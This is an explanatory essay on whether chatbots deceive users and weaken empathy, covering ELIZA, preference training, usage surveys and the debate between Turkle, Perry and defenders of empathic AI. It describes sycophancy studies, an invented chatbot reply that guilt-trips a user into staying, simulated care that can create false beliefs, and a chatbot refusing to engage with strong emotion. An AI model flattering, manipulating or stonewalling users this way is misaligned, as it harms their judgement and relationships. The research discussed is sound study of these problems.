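# Do AI chatbots deceive their users and weaken empathy and self-reflection?

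## Chatbots as confidants and the main concepts

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Most chatbots today, including ChatGPT, run on a large language model, a statistical model trained on a very large amount of text to predict which words come next. People use chatbots mostly to look things up and get work done. Many also tell them about quarrels, break-ups and low moods, and some use a companion chatbot such as Replika, which its maker sells as a friend or partner. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a program that writes "I'm here for you" deceives the reader, and whether confiding in such a program weakens empathy for others and the habit of examining oneself.

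### ELIZA

The dispute is nearly as old as the chatbot. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA in the early 1960s. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), a history of the program, he wanted a platform for research into conversation between people and machines and did not intend to invent the chatbot. ELIZA held almost no information about the world. As Weizenbaum explained in *ELIZA* (1966), it scanned each typed sentence for a keyword, split the sentence using a template attached to that word, and used the pieces to build a reply. For example, it answered "I am" followed by any words with "How long have you been" followed by the same words. If it found no keyword, it printed an empty remark or went back to something the user had typed earlier.

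Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns patients' own words back to them. Weizenbaum chose this role because a psychiatrist who hears about a boat ride can answer "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant. The patient assumes that the question has a purpose, and from that assumption gets the sense that somebody is listening and understands.

Weizenbaum was surprised by how readily people attributed understanding to his program, ELIZA. His *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967) describes how his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine, typed a few sentences to it and then asked him to leave the room. Other users still felt a sense of intimacy after he had explained to them how the program worked, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First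 Chatbot*. By 1976 he was writing of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", as quoted in *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (Berry and Ciston, 2024). Later writers gave the name "ELIZA effect" to this tendency to read far more understanding into a computer's words than the program warrants.

A good deal of argument has relied on this anecdote. Berry and Ciston, who searched the archives for the secretary, once discussed whether she was a composite or a fiction, though they later became fairly sure of her name. Weizenbaum also told new users of DOCTOR to pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist, so some of them may simply have been doing as he asked. "Delusional" is only one reading of the secretary's request, since she knew she was typing to a program and may have wanted privacy for the same reason people do when they write a diary.

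### How training produces warmth and agreement

ELIZA expressed sympathy in stock phrases that a programmer had written, whereas a modern chatbot learns to do so through training. The model is first trained to predict the next word in text that people wrote, much of it in the first person and addressed to one another. In such text, a line like "my father died last week" is usually followed by some version of "I'm so sorry", so the model learns to produce the condolence, including the "I". Developers then train it on sample conversations in which an assistant answers requests and refers to itself as "I".

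Developers next train the model on human ratings. The model produces two or more replies to the same message, a rater picks the best one, and the developers train a second model to predict such choices. This second model can score any reply, and the developers adjust the chatbot until its replies score highly. If raters prefer a warm reply to a cool one in 60 comparisons out of 100, the warm reply gets the higher score, and the adjustment can push the chatbot towards warmth in nearly every conversation. The same can happen with agreement if people like hearing that they are right. The ratings don't measure how the user is doing a month later. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) highlights that developers train models to win approval in brief exchanges, but people then use them for months.

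In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 participants hold short conversations with three unlabelled chatbots, one that affirmed the user's views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they most wanted to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to explain that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity. The participants were not rating replies for a developer, so the study is only indirect evidence about training, but such ratings would pick up this kind of preference for agreement.

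The models have also changed. Kirk and colleagues put 100 test prompts to each of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and scored the replies from 1 to 10 for what they call relationship-seeking, which covers humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal investment in the user. The average rose by 0.95 points a year. Another language model did the scoring. The trend alone does not show that ratings caused the rise, since companies also deliberately choose their products' personalities.

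### How many people confide in chatbots

Published figures run from under 2% to over 70%. Most of the spread comes from what the researchers counted.

The low figures are shares of messages or conversations. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, put emotional support, advice and companionship at 2.9% of conversations. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that 11% of use falls under "Expressing", a category that also includes play and exploration.

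Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 British adults whose make-up matched the census and found that 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT were far more commonly used for this (68%) than products designed for companionship (5%). All the respondents had agreed to join a month-long trial of conversations with AI, which may have attracted people who already liked the idea.

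The two kinds of figure are compatible because one counts messages and the other counts people. If someone sends a thousand messages in a year and nineteen are about a divorce, those make up only 1.9% of the messages, but the sender still counts as one person who has discussed personal matters with a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues' sample shows the same pattern. Among 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of the conversations collected, yet about four-fifths of the participants had used AI for social purposes at least once.

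The message counts may also understate how often people get emotional support from chatbots. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that this support often arises during an ordinary task. For example, a request for help with an email to a manager may turn into a conversation about the manager, and a classifier could well label the exchange as writing.

Newer American surveys give lower figures than the British one. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and one in ten adults, or roughly a fifth of chatbot users, used them for emotional support or advice. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) puts the share for companionship at 4%. Among adults under 30, one in five get emotional support from chatbots,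 twice the average (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

Elon University's May 2026 survey, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), classes 27% of American internet users as "AI companion users". The label is broad because entertainment was one of the seven uses that qualified people for it, and 66% of the group had used a chatbot for that. About 10% of internet users (38% of the group) had asked for advice on personal matters, and about 5% (20% of the group) had turned to AI when lonely, close to Pew's results.

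Figures for teenagers also need careful reading. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026) reports that 12% of Americans aged 13 to 17 use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 16% for casual conversation. It also cites a widely quoted survey in which 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion, including those who tried one only once. According to *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), 33% of the 1,060 teenagers in that survey had used companions for social purposes, including role-play and conversation practice. The same paper cites a global survey from June 2025 in which 70.5% of respondents had used AI for emotional support. That figure is an outlier, since surveys of American and British adults, whose questions vary, range from about a tenth to a third.

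### The main concepts

One invented example can illustrate all the terms. A woman arrives an hour late to her sister's birthday dinner. Her sister jokes about it in front of the guests. The woman shouts at her and leaves, and that night she describes the evening to a chatbot.

She ends her message by apologizing for keeping the chatbot up so late. This is anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits to something that is not human. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* (Monteith, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) lists design choices that encourage it: a human name, informal language, a delay that makes the reply look typed, and repeating what the user has just written, which was ELIZA's main technique. It is hard to measure how much people anthropomorphize chatbots. In the Elon survey, 36% of companion users agreed that AI "cares about my well-being", and 31% considered their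 chatbot a friend. But when the same people had to choose one of three descriptions of the relationship, only 17% chose "somewhat like a friend or confidante" and 45% chose "just a tool", according to the full tables that Rainie and Husser (2026) published under the same title.

The chatbot answers that the evening must have hurt and that it is there for her. This reply is an example of simulated empathy, which is language that expresses understanding and concern, whether or not the chatbot has either.

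Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief, though philosophers dispute whether it also requires intent. A user might ask a chatbot whether it has thought about her since yesterday, and it might reply that it has been worrying about her all day. The chatbot did no worrying between her messages, so if she believes the reply, it has deceived her in the sense that does not require intent. It has not deceived her if she takes it as a pleasantry. One respondent in the Elon survey wrote that AI does not care about its user but is "good at making me feel like it does". This respondent feels cared for without believing that the AI cares, and much of the later argument depends on such cases.

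When she types that she is going to ring her sister, the chatbot replies that it will feel abandoned if she leaves now. Manipulation means influencing someone by bypassing their judgement, or exploiting its weaknesses, instead of giving reasons. The reply pressures her through guilt without giving her a reason to stay. This can work even if she knows the program has no feelings, so manipulation does not require deception.

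She asks whether she was right to walk out, and the chatbot tells her that she was completely right and owes nobody an apology. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user when this is not warranted. Here, her lateness and the shouting make it unwarranted. Some experiments measure sycophancy by whether the chatbot endorses a factual error, and others by whether it endorses the user's conduct in a quarrel. Ibrahim and colleagues instructed their chatbot to affirm the user's views throughout, so their results concern constant affirmation, whether or not the user deserved it.

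Now suppose the chatbot instead asks the woman how the dinner looked to her sister. She writes that her sister had spent an hour making excuses for her to the guests. Working out her sister's view is perspective-taking, the main part of cognitive empathy, which is understanding another person's state of mind. If she also feels some of her sister's embarrassment, that is affective empathy, and wanting to make it up to her is empathic concern. A person can have one of these without the others. A swindler, for example, may understand other people very well and not care about them at all, so a study that measures only one part can't establish the others.

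Finally, the chatbot asks why the joke stung so much, and she answers that she had envied her sister for months and had half wanted a fight. This is an example of self-reflection, which means examining one's own motives, feelings and conduct, including one's part in a conflict.

### Reading an effect size

Experiments on these questions usually compare the average scores of two groups. The effect size d is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their group's average. Ibrahim and colleagues asked people who had talked with a chatbot for three weeks to rate their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.51 in the group with the sycophantic chatbot and 5.70 in the group with the neutral one. The difference is 0.19 points and the standard deviation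 is a little under one point, so d = 0.20.

If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a difference of that size means the curves overlap by about 92%, so nobody could tell from one person's answer which chatbot that person had used. A random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random person from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbots made no difference.

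By convention, psychologists call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A small shift can still matter for the number of people with extreme scores. If everyone's score falls by 0.2 standard deviations, the share of people more than two standard deviations below the old average rises from about 2.3% to 3.6%, an increase of more than half. But an average can't show whether everyone's score fell slightly or a few people's scores fell a lot while most stayed the same. Some studies report β instead of d. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, β is also measured in standard deviations, so their β of −0.10 for loneliness is half the size of the effect on satisfaction.

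### Three views

Critics such as the sociologist Sherry Turkle argue that chatbots deceive people by simulating care, and that confiding in them weakens empathy and self-reflection. Defenders reply that users who know they are typing to a machine are not deceived, and that many of them feel better or think more clearly afterwards. Others argue that the effect depends on whether a company designs its chatbot to flatter users and keep them talking, or to question them and direct them back to other people.

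## The case that chatbots deceive and weaken empathy

The fullest statement of the critics' case comes from Turkle (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy*, a book about people who talk to machines at every stage of life, from childhood to the approach of death. Her argument has six steps:

1. A chatbot that writes "I" presents itself as someone who cares about the user.
2. Nobody is there, so nobody cares.
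3. People respond as if somebody did, even when they know better.
4. Over time they come to accept the performance of empathy as enough.
5. They then judge friends and family by what the chatbot delivers.
6. Empathy, patience and the ability to be alone grow through friction, disappointment and solitude. People who turn to chatbots get less of this practice, so the capacities weaken.

Surveys cannot settle what a chatbot's "I" means or whether it refers to anyone, because these are conceptual questions. The other four steps are empirical predictions about how people will behave, so evidence could show them to be false.

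### The chatbot's "I"

Turkle told Laine Perfas (2026), in *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What’s the harm?*, that using the first person is "the original sin of chatbots". She said a user may have a wonderful conversation with ChatGPT, but afterwards "it doesn't care if you cook pasta or kill yourself".

People also name their cars, and this isn't usually called deception. Cooperman (2026) writes in *Artificial Intimacy*, an essay that shares the book's title, that she has named every car she ever drove. Turkle calls this a projection of personhood onto the inanimate. A car does nothing to confirm the personality its driver invents, whereas a chatbot produces sentences such as "I'm worried about you".

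Turkle also says that a program deceives whenever it uses the word "I". That is too broad if deception means causing a false belief, since a user who reads "I found three flights to Lisbon" probably forms no false belief about anyone. Her claim is more plausible for "I care about you", though philosophers disagree about whether this deceives users who know they are typing to a machine.

Some people dispute the claim that chatbots have no inner life. Gleick, in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, describes how the biologist Richard Dawkins spent hours talking with Claude and decided that it was conscious, although Claude had written that it did not know whether it had an inner life. Claude's statements can't settle the question, because a model trained on human writing could produce them whether or not it was conscious. But Turkle's argument doesn't need a theory of consciousness. Even if a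 chatbot had experiences, it might not care what happened to the user after the conversation.

### Turkle's method and the chatbot that played her mother

Turkle trained as a sociologist and clinical psychologist and also works as an ethnographer, studying people in their own surroundings. She told Kane, DelViscio and colleagues, in *Are AI chatbots making us less human?*, that she began at MIT by asking how early personal computers changed the way people thought about themselves. She then asked the same question about talking toys, online games, social media and eventually chatbots. Her evidence is mostly interviews, clinical observation and fieldwork.

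Turkle's idea that people are disposed to respond came from the toys. A Tamagotchi, a digital pet from the 1990s, needed regular feeding, and children who looked after one came to love it and to feel that it loved them. Turkle concluded that caring for something, even something very simple, is enough to produce attachment.

Adults also respond to chatbots' expressions of sympathy. In *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI*, from the preface to a new edition of an earlier book, Turkle recalls giving a talk at a class reunion after 71 classmates had died in the previous five years. During the talk, she told ChatGPT on her phone that she was stressed and had not slept, and a warm male voice answered, "Sherry, that is very hard." The reply surprised her, although she had been talking to the program for days. She spent the rest of the talk arguing that chatbots cannot know or hear anyone. In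 the following days, her classmates asked her to help them install it. She presents this as a failure to engage with her warning, but they may have understood it and still wanted the program.

Turkle's most personal case concerns her mother, Harriet, who died of cancer in 1968 after hiding the illness from her. So (2026) recounts in *How Computers Reprogrammed Our Inner Lives* that a research associate gave Turkle's memoir to ChatGPT and told it to play Harriet. Turkle asked the simulated Harriet if she was safe now that she was dead, and the program answered with a peaceful seaside scene. Turkle found the words sentimental and full of clichés and knew that nobody was speaking to her. Yet she could not look away, and went on to ask why Harriet had left her father.

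Turkle's reaction is good evidence that knowing about such programs does not stop people from responding to them this way, since few people know more about them than she does. But she did not accept the performance as enough, so her case gives little support to the claim that people come to do so. It is also unclear how much of her reaction was due to the chatbot, because the program was drawing on her own memoir. A daughter who never reconciled with her mother might stare just as long at an old letter.

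Her interviews have the same limits. They can reveal experiences that nobody would have thought to include in a questionnaire and trace how one feeling led to another in a person's life, but they can't establish how common an experience is or what would have happened without the chatbot. In Data & Society's *All the Lonely People*, another interview study, participants often began by saying that they knew the chatbot wasn't real, which fits Turkle's account of people responding to chatbots without believing they are real. But one participant blamed loneliness and isolation for turning to ChatGPT more and more, so in that case the loneliness came before the increased use.

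### Perry on the cost of empathy

Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argued in a 2023 article that performed empathy should not be enough. People like AI-written empathy until they learn that an AI wrote it. Perry thinks this is because they no longer feel that anyone shares their pain or joy, and because the reply took no effort. Human empathy takes time and effort, she argues, and both are limited, so giving them to someone shows that the person matters. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* (Tagesson and Stenseke, 2024) quotes her article and disputes it.

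In *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), Perry extends this argument, claiming that people can infer from someone's empathy how close that person is to them and how committed that person will be in future. Suppose, as an invented example, that a colleague who values you would stay an hour after work to hear about your divorce 80% of the time, and one who doesn't would stay 10% of the time. If you started with even odds that your colleague values you, their staying raises the probability to about 89% (0.8 / 0.9). A chatbot will listen for an hour to anyone, so its patience doesn't change the probability that it values you.

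Perry has tested part of this. The Justice's *Psychology department colloquium* (2026) reports on an experiment in which 1,000 people aged 18 to 35 described a recent emotional event. Half expected a reply from ChatGPT and half from a person, but ChatGPT wrote all the replies. People valued the replies less when they thought an AI had written them. In a second experiment, ChatGPT wrote three sorts of reply. When it only named the user's feelings ("it seems like you're very angry or sad"), the supposed author made little difference. When it claimed to share the feelings or offered support such as "I'm here for you", people valued the reply more if they thought a person had written it. Her theory predicts this, because a description of someone's mood can be accurate whoever writes it, but a promise to be there is worth something only if the author can keep it. According to BFHU's *Why Human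 Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025), the preference for supposedly human replies held across nine studies with over 6,000 participants.

These results support Perry but count somewhat against Turkle. If people rate empathy lower once they know it comes from a machine, they have not yet accepted the pretence as enough. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, tested this more directly by letting people choose. In the first study, 152 participants imagined 20 painful situations, such as arriving to visit a father who had just died, and each time picked a reply from a deck truthfully labelled "human" or "AI". They picked the human deck 57% of the time, and two further studies gave 58% and 62%. Most people therefore leaned slightly towards humans, but a quarter of those in the first study chose the AI in most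 rounds. Participants also rated the AI's replies as better.

The participants even thought that more effort had gone into the AI's replies, by 0.61 points on a five-point scale in the first study. This complicates the argument from effort. The human replies came from five undergraduate assistants who each wrote 40, and they may well have put little effort into some of them. But readers seem to judge effort partly from the words themselves, so a chatbot can give the impression of effort without making any. In the second study, perceived effort raised ratings of empathy more for human replies than for AI ones, which suggests that effort still matters more to readers when it comes from a person.

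Tagesson and Stenseke object that the value of empathy does not depend on what the receiver thinks of the giver. A parent's empathy is good for a child who doubts that it is genuine. They also cite an experiment in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic, and argue that nobody would value these people's hugs less as a result. This second argument is weaker, because a hug takes time and attention whatever the giver believes about empathy. Tagesson and Stenseke also expect that people will start to see artificial empathy as genuine as chatbots become more personal. Turkle expects much the same change, but she regards it as the harm while they regard it as an opportunity, so a study that found it would not end their disagreement.

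### Friction and truth

Perry also argues that criticism, pushback and misunderstandings, which she calls friction, are essential for moral growth and a sense of responsibility, according to the Miami Herald. Her *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary in *Science*, accompanied a study of sycophancy by Myra Cheng and colleagues. "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it," she says in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. She predicts that the more distorted feedback people get, the less they will know how to navigate social life.

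The woman who shouted at her sister over a birthday dinner was an hour late to it. A friend who was there could remind her of that. The chatbot has only her account, so if she leaves out the lateness, even a chatbot built to disagree can't bring it up.

In Harvard Gazette's *‘If you’re boring, it’s good to know that you’re being boring,’* Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, calls chatbots "the ultimate bullshitters" because they care about nothing, do not track the truth and say whatever people prefer. A speaker who tracks the truth gives a different answer when the facts are different. So the chatbot that told the woman she was right was tracking the truth only if it would have told her otherwise had she been wrong. A study by Cheng and colleagues gives Véliz some support. It tested 11 language models on posts from an online forum where readers had largely agreed that the poster was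 at fault, and the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average.

Véliz's charge goes too far as a claim about everything chatbots say. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor on the same panel, pointed out that chatbots have become much more accurate, especially in medical diagnosis. Developers can check a diagnosis or a calculation and train the model towards the right answer. But a family quarrel often has no agreed answer to check, and the user's approval may be the only signal developers can train on. The charge is therefore most convincing for the personal conversations that worry Turkle.

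Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026), in *Against frictionless AI*, extend the argument to loneliness. They compare it to hunger because it is unpleasant but pushes people to act, for example by ringing a friend or accepting an invitation. A companion chatbot may relieve the feeling and remove the push. Bloom and Inzlicht are not habitual critics of such AI, and earlier co-wrote *In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues). *Against frictionless AI* also argues that moderate difficulty helps people grow but too much overwhelms them, and that it would be cruel to deny a chatbot to an isolated widow of 85.

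### What would count against the predictions

Turkle told Hayes (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*, that "we start to judge our human interactions by what the chatbot can deliver". Like the other empirical steps in the argument, this claim is specific enough to test.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| People respond emotionally to a chatbot even when they know what it is | Clear reminders that it is a program remove the comfort and the attachment |
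| With use, people come to accept simulated empathy as enough | Over months of use, their preference for human empathy stays the same or grows |
| They judge other people by the chatbot's standard | People assigned to use a chatbot remain as satisfied with friends and partners as people assigned not to |
| They get less practice with difficult relationships | Users see others as often as before, and raise disagreements with them as often |
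| Empathy, tolerance of conflict and the ability to be alone decline | After long use, users do as well as non-users on tests of these abilities, and their friends notice no change |
| The young suffer most | Teenagers who use chatbots heavily develop these abilities at the same rate as similar teenagers who don't |

Ibrahim and colleagues found a small drop in satisfaction with other people among users of a sycophantic chatbot. This supports the prediction for flattering chatbots, but it does not show that neutral ones do harm.

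Self-reports are a weak test of whether people have settled for less, because a critic can treat users' unhappiness with their chatbot as harm and their happiness as a sign that their standards have fallen. Reports from friends, or records of what users do after a quarrel, avoid this problem.

Some of the claims made for the book also go beyond the evidence. The summary on Turkle's departmental page says over 70% of teenagers "rely on" AI for companionship and emotional support, but the widely quoted figure of 72% includes those who had tried an AI companion only once. It also blames chatbots for a generation "more alienated, depressed, and lonely than ever before", a causal claim that interviews can't support.

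### From accepting to losing the capacity

The weakest step in the argument is the one from accepting simulated empathy to losing the capacity for real empathy. People who accept the simulation may still be able to empathize, just as someone who is content with ready meals may still know how to cook. More importantly, Turkle worries about the capacity to give empathy, whereas a person who confides in a chatbot is receiving something that looks like it. If the woman tells a chatbot about the dinner instead of telling a friend, the friend is the one who misses a chance to practise empathy.

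Turkle can answer that friendship is reciprocal. People who listen to a friend expect the friend to listen to them later, and a person who stops asking for comfort may find that fewer people ask them for it. But this argument holds only if chatbots replace conversations with people rather than time the user would have spent alone, if the user gets too little practice at empathy elsewhere, such as at work or with children, and if empathy fades without practice. Any of these assumptions could be false, even if millions of people find simulated empathy satisfying.

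The argument is stronger where people use chatbots to express empathy for others. Inzlicht and colleagues worry that people will rely on AI to express concern and become less able to do it themselves, as drivers who rely on a satnav may lose some of their sense of direction. Someone who has a chatbot write a condolence letter skips the effort of imagining the other person's grief. They also note that AI might help people express empathy, and APS's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* describes a study in which volunteers on a mental health platform wrote messages with AI suggestions. Raters often found these messages more empathic than ones people had written alone. This result does not show whether the volunteers would write better messages once the suggestions stopped.

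The case is also stronger for the young. Zohar and colleagues argue that the loss of corrective feedback matters more for an adolescent who is still learning to form relationships than for an older person without living friends or relatives. A few months with a chatbot are unlikely to erase what a 50-year-old has learned from decades of quarrels and reconciliations, but a 13-year-old who takes every quarrel to a chatbot might never learn how to make up with a friend. Testing the child before and after a few weeks of use could easily miss this harm, because the child would be failing to gain a skill rather than losing one. Researchers would have to follow teenagers for years and compare them with others who were similar at the start.

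## The case that chatbots help, and the case that design decides

Inzlicht and colleagues favour empathic AI, though they list many of the dangers that worry Turkle. They had previously disagreed with one another about whether empathy is a good guide at all. They set aside whether a machine can have empathy and ask what simulated empathy does for the person who receives it. They argue that human welfare could rise if chatbots make more people feel understood and cared for.

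### Sympathy that does not run out

The argument that chatbots help starts with the shortcomings of human sympathy. People get tired of listening. They often avoid empathizing with strangers, feel more for members of their own group, and bend the rules for someone they feel sorry for. Inzlicht and colleagues gave ChatGPT prompts based on classic empathy experiments and found none of these tendencies. It responded to strangers as warmly as to anyone else and did not become less warm over time.

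It is not surprising that a program doesn't tire, but its impartiality is less certain because the researchers tested only one chatbot, using their own prompts. Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*, warn that models learn mostly from the language of well-represented groups and may serve other users less accurately and less safely.

People may also tell a program things they would hide from a person. Someone who has started drinking in the mornings may find it easier to tell a chatbot than a brother. Inzlicht and colleagues cite research in which people disclosed more to a virtual agent because they worried less about being judged, and an experiment in which people felt as good after confiding in a chatbot as after confiding in a person. They add that people may benefit even when they know they are talking to a program, since viewers become absorbed in television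 characters they know to be fictional.

The argument is most persuasive for people who have nobody else. Maurich Novelli and colleagues oppose presenting chatbots as companions, but they quote a user whose chatbot had refused to respond to strong emotion: "it seems like you lost your last chance to talk to people." Without the chatbot, this user may have had no one to talk to. Defenders compare a chatbot with that situation, rather than with a good friend as critics tend to do.

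Turkle rejects the claim that there are too few people to provide care. She told Laine Perfas that societies are cutting therapy and social work while they pay for data centres, and that the technology industry makes loneliness worse and then sells a cure. She may be right about the causes, but future funding doesn't help someone on a waiting list now. Her point is stronger as a warning to governments, which may feel less pressure to hire therapists if people on the list complain less because they have a chatbot.

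*Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* accepts much of the defence of chatbots but draws the opposite conclusion. It agrees that asking friends for sympathy is often an imposition, that friends tend to offer advice when people want comfort, and that therapy is expensive. It argues that because chatbots avoid these problems, people will stop asking each other for empathy and stop giving it. Like Turkle's argument, this holds only if chatbots replace conversations with people.

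### How readers rate AI replies

Defenders often cite a comparison of ChatGPT with doctors who answer patients' questions on Reddit. Health professionals read both sets of answers without knowing who had written them. They rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'.

*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviews that study and 14 others, all of which compared chatbots with doctors, nurses or other health staff on questions from real patients. In 13 of the 15, a chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy. A slightly different set of 13 studies gave figures that could be combined in a meta-analysis, which is a weighted average of results. ChatGPT scored 0.87 standard deviations higher than the professionals, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.20. With a difference of that size,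 a random reply from ChatGPT would seem more empathic than a random reply from a professional about 73% of the time.

The results ranged from 0.99 in favour of dermatologists to 2.08 in favour of ChatGPT over the staff who answer patients' complaints. An estimated 97% of this variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. The average of 0.87 is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in any particular clinic.

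The raters were clinicians, students, members of the public or other patients, never the patients who had asked the questions. They judged only written text, without the nods and tone of voice that convey much of a doctor's sympathy. Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated measures, often a single question such as "how empathetic is the response?" In the only study with a validated questionnaire, chatbots scored just 0.15 standard deviations higher than neurologists, although that study used only four patient emails.

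Two other details make the lead look less secure. Only two studies had clinicians answer their own patients with the records in front of them, and their results conflicted. ChatGPT led by 0.48 in one, and the dermatologists led by 0.99 in the other. Length also seems to matter. In a study of plastic surgery questions, ChatGPT's full answers scored higher than the staff's, but its brief answers did not score significantly differently from the staff's. Part of the advantage may be that a chatbot can write a much longer kind reply than a doctor can in the same time.

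The pattern also appears outside medicine. According to Maurich Novelli and colleagues, people who receive the replies, not just outside raters, tend to rate those from AI as more empathic, as they did in Wenger and colleagues' experiments.

### Being heard and being helped

Howcroft and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the difference in ratings affects patients' health. They cite evidence linking clinicians' empathy to less pain and distress, but that evidence comes from human clinicians. A doctor's sympathy may work partly because the patient expects the doctor to act on it, and Perry's *Empathy as a predictive signal* gives a reason to doubt that a chatbot's sympathy creates the same expectation.

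One answer is that being heard is sometimes the only help possible. Nobody can fix a bereavement, but a widower who feels less alone for an evening has still been helped. This answer works less well for a quarrel. The woman who stormed out of the birthday dinner may feel much better after talking to a chatbot, even though her sister still won't speak to her.

Defenders can also point to a national randomised trial, cited by Maurich Novelli and colleagues, in which a chatbot that experts had adapted for mental health reduced depression, anxiety and the risk of eating disorders. This is better evidence that chatbots help than any rating of empathy. But the trial tested a specialised product, and its sympathetic wording may not have caused the improvement. For ordinary advice, *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites less encouraging research, in which people readily took personal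 advice from AI but their well-being did not improve.

Inzlicht and colleagues do not defend every chatbot. They call it dishonest and manipulative to offer simulated empathy without telling people where it comes from. They also worry that unconditional sympathy could encourage cruelty, for example by validating someone's wish to exploit a partner. Both concerns are about how a company builds and presents its product, and some researchers think those choices determine whether a chatbot helps or harms its users.

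### What a single rating rewards

On this view, whether a chatbot does good or harm depends on how it is designed and used. One may flatter a lonely teenager until four in the morning, while another may ask an awkward question and suggest ringing a friend. Maurich Novelli and colleagues propose asking when, for whom and through what patterns of use a chatbot supports or disrupts human relationships. The amount of use and the user's circumstances matter as well as the wording of the chatbot's replies.

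Many who hold this view are not optimistic about what companies will build if left alone. Anderson and colleagues explain that the ratings developers collect cover a single session, but the results that matter in personal advice, such as a mended friendship or a decision without regret, come weeks later, when the company is usually not checking. Even if it did check, it could hardly tell which of 400 replies in January had saved a friendship in March. Developers therefore train on approval, which they can measure at once. Financial incentives also favor approval, because a company that charges by use or counts returning users gains from a longer conversation even when the user would do better to stop.

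If the argument is right, people should like such a chatbot more at first than they do later. Kirk and colleagues found this in their month-long trial. A relationship-seeking chatbot began with an 11-point lead on a 100-point scale of how engaging it was, then lost part of that lead.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested the first link, the claim that raters reward agreement. They work at Meta, which makes chatbots. They had a language model score how far each reply in three collections of human ratings agreed with the user. In the first collection, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points, with ties in the rest. The gaps in the other two collections were 8.6 and 1.5 points. Some of the preference was harmless, because raters often favoured agreement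 when the user was right.

The results for personal matters are less reassuring. One collection consists of votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. When these users made a mistaken claim about morality or other people, the gap in favour of agreement was 23.4 points, compared with 14.2 for correct factual claims. In a collection that researchers gathered in five countries to capture a range of values, the gap for such mistaken claims was −2.3, so raters slightly preferred the reply that agreed less. The bias depends on whom developers ask and how, as the design view would predict. Training can amplify even a small gap.

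Flattery has sources besides ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also gave 14 models a short profile of the user just before the question, as a chatbot with a memory might have, and inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points. In another test, they trained a small model using an automated judge instead of human raters. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when they told the judge to reward qualities such as supportiveness and empathy than when they told it to play these qualities down.

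Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the chatbot carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them. The chatbot would have to give reasons for disagreeing, and the user could overrule it. Keeping the mode voluntary avoids paternalism, but the people with the most to gain may never switch it on. Someone who wants to hear that she was right to walk out of a dinner, for example, is unlikely to choose a chatbot that might challenge her.

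### Training a model to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found that the obvious compromise of keeping the warmth and removing the flattery is harder than it sounds. They collected 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite each in a warmer style with the same content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

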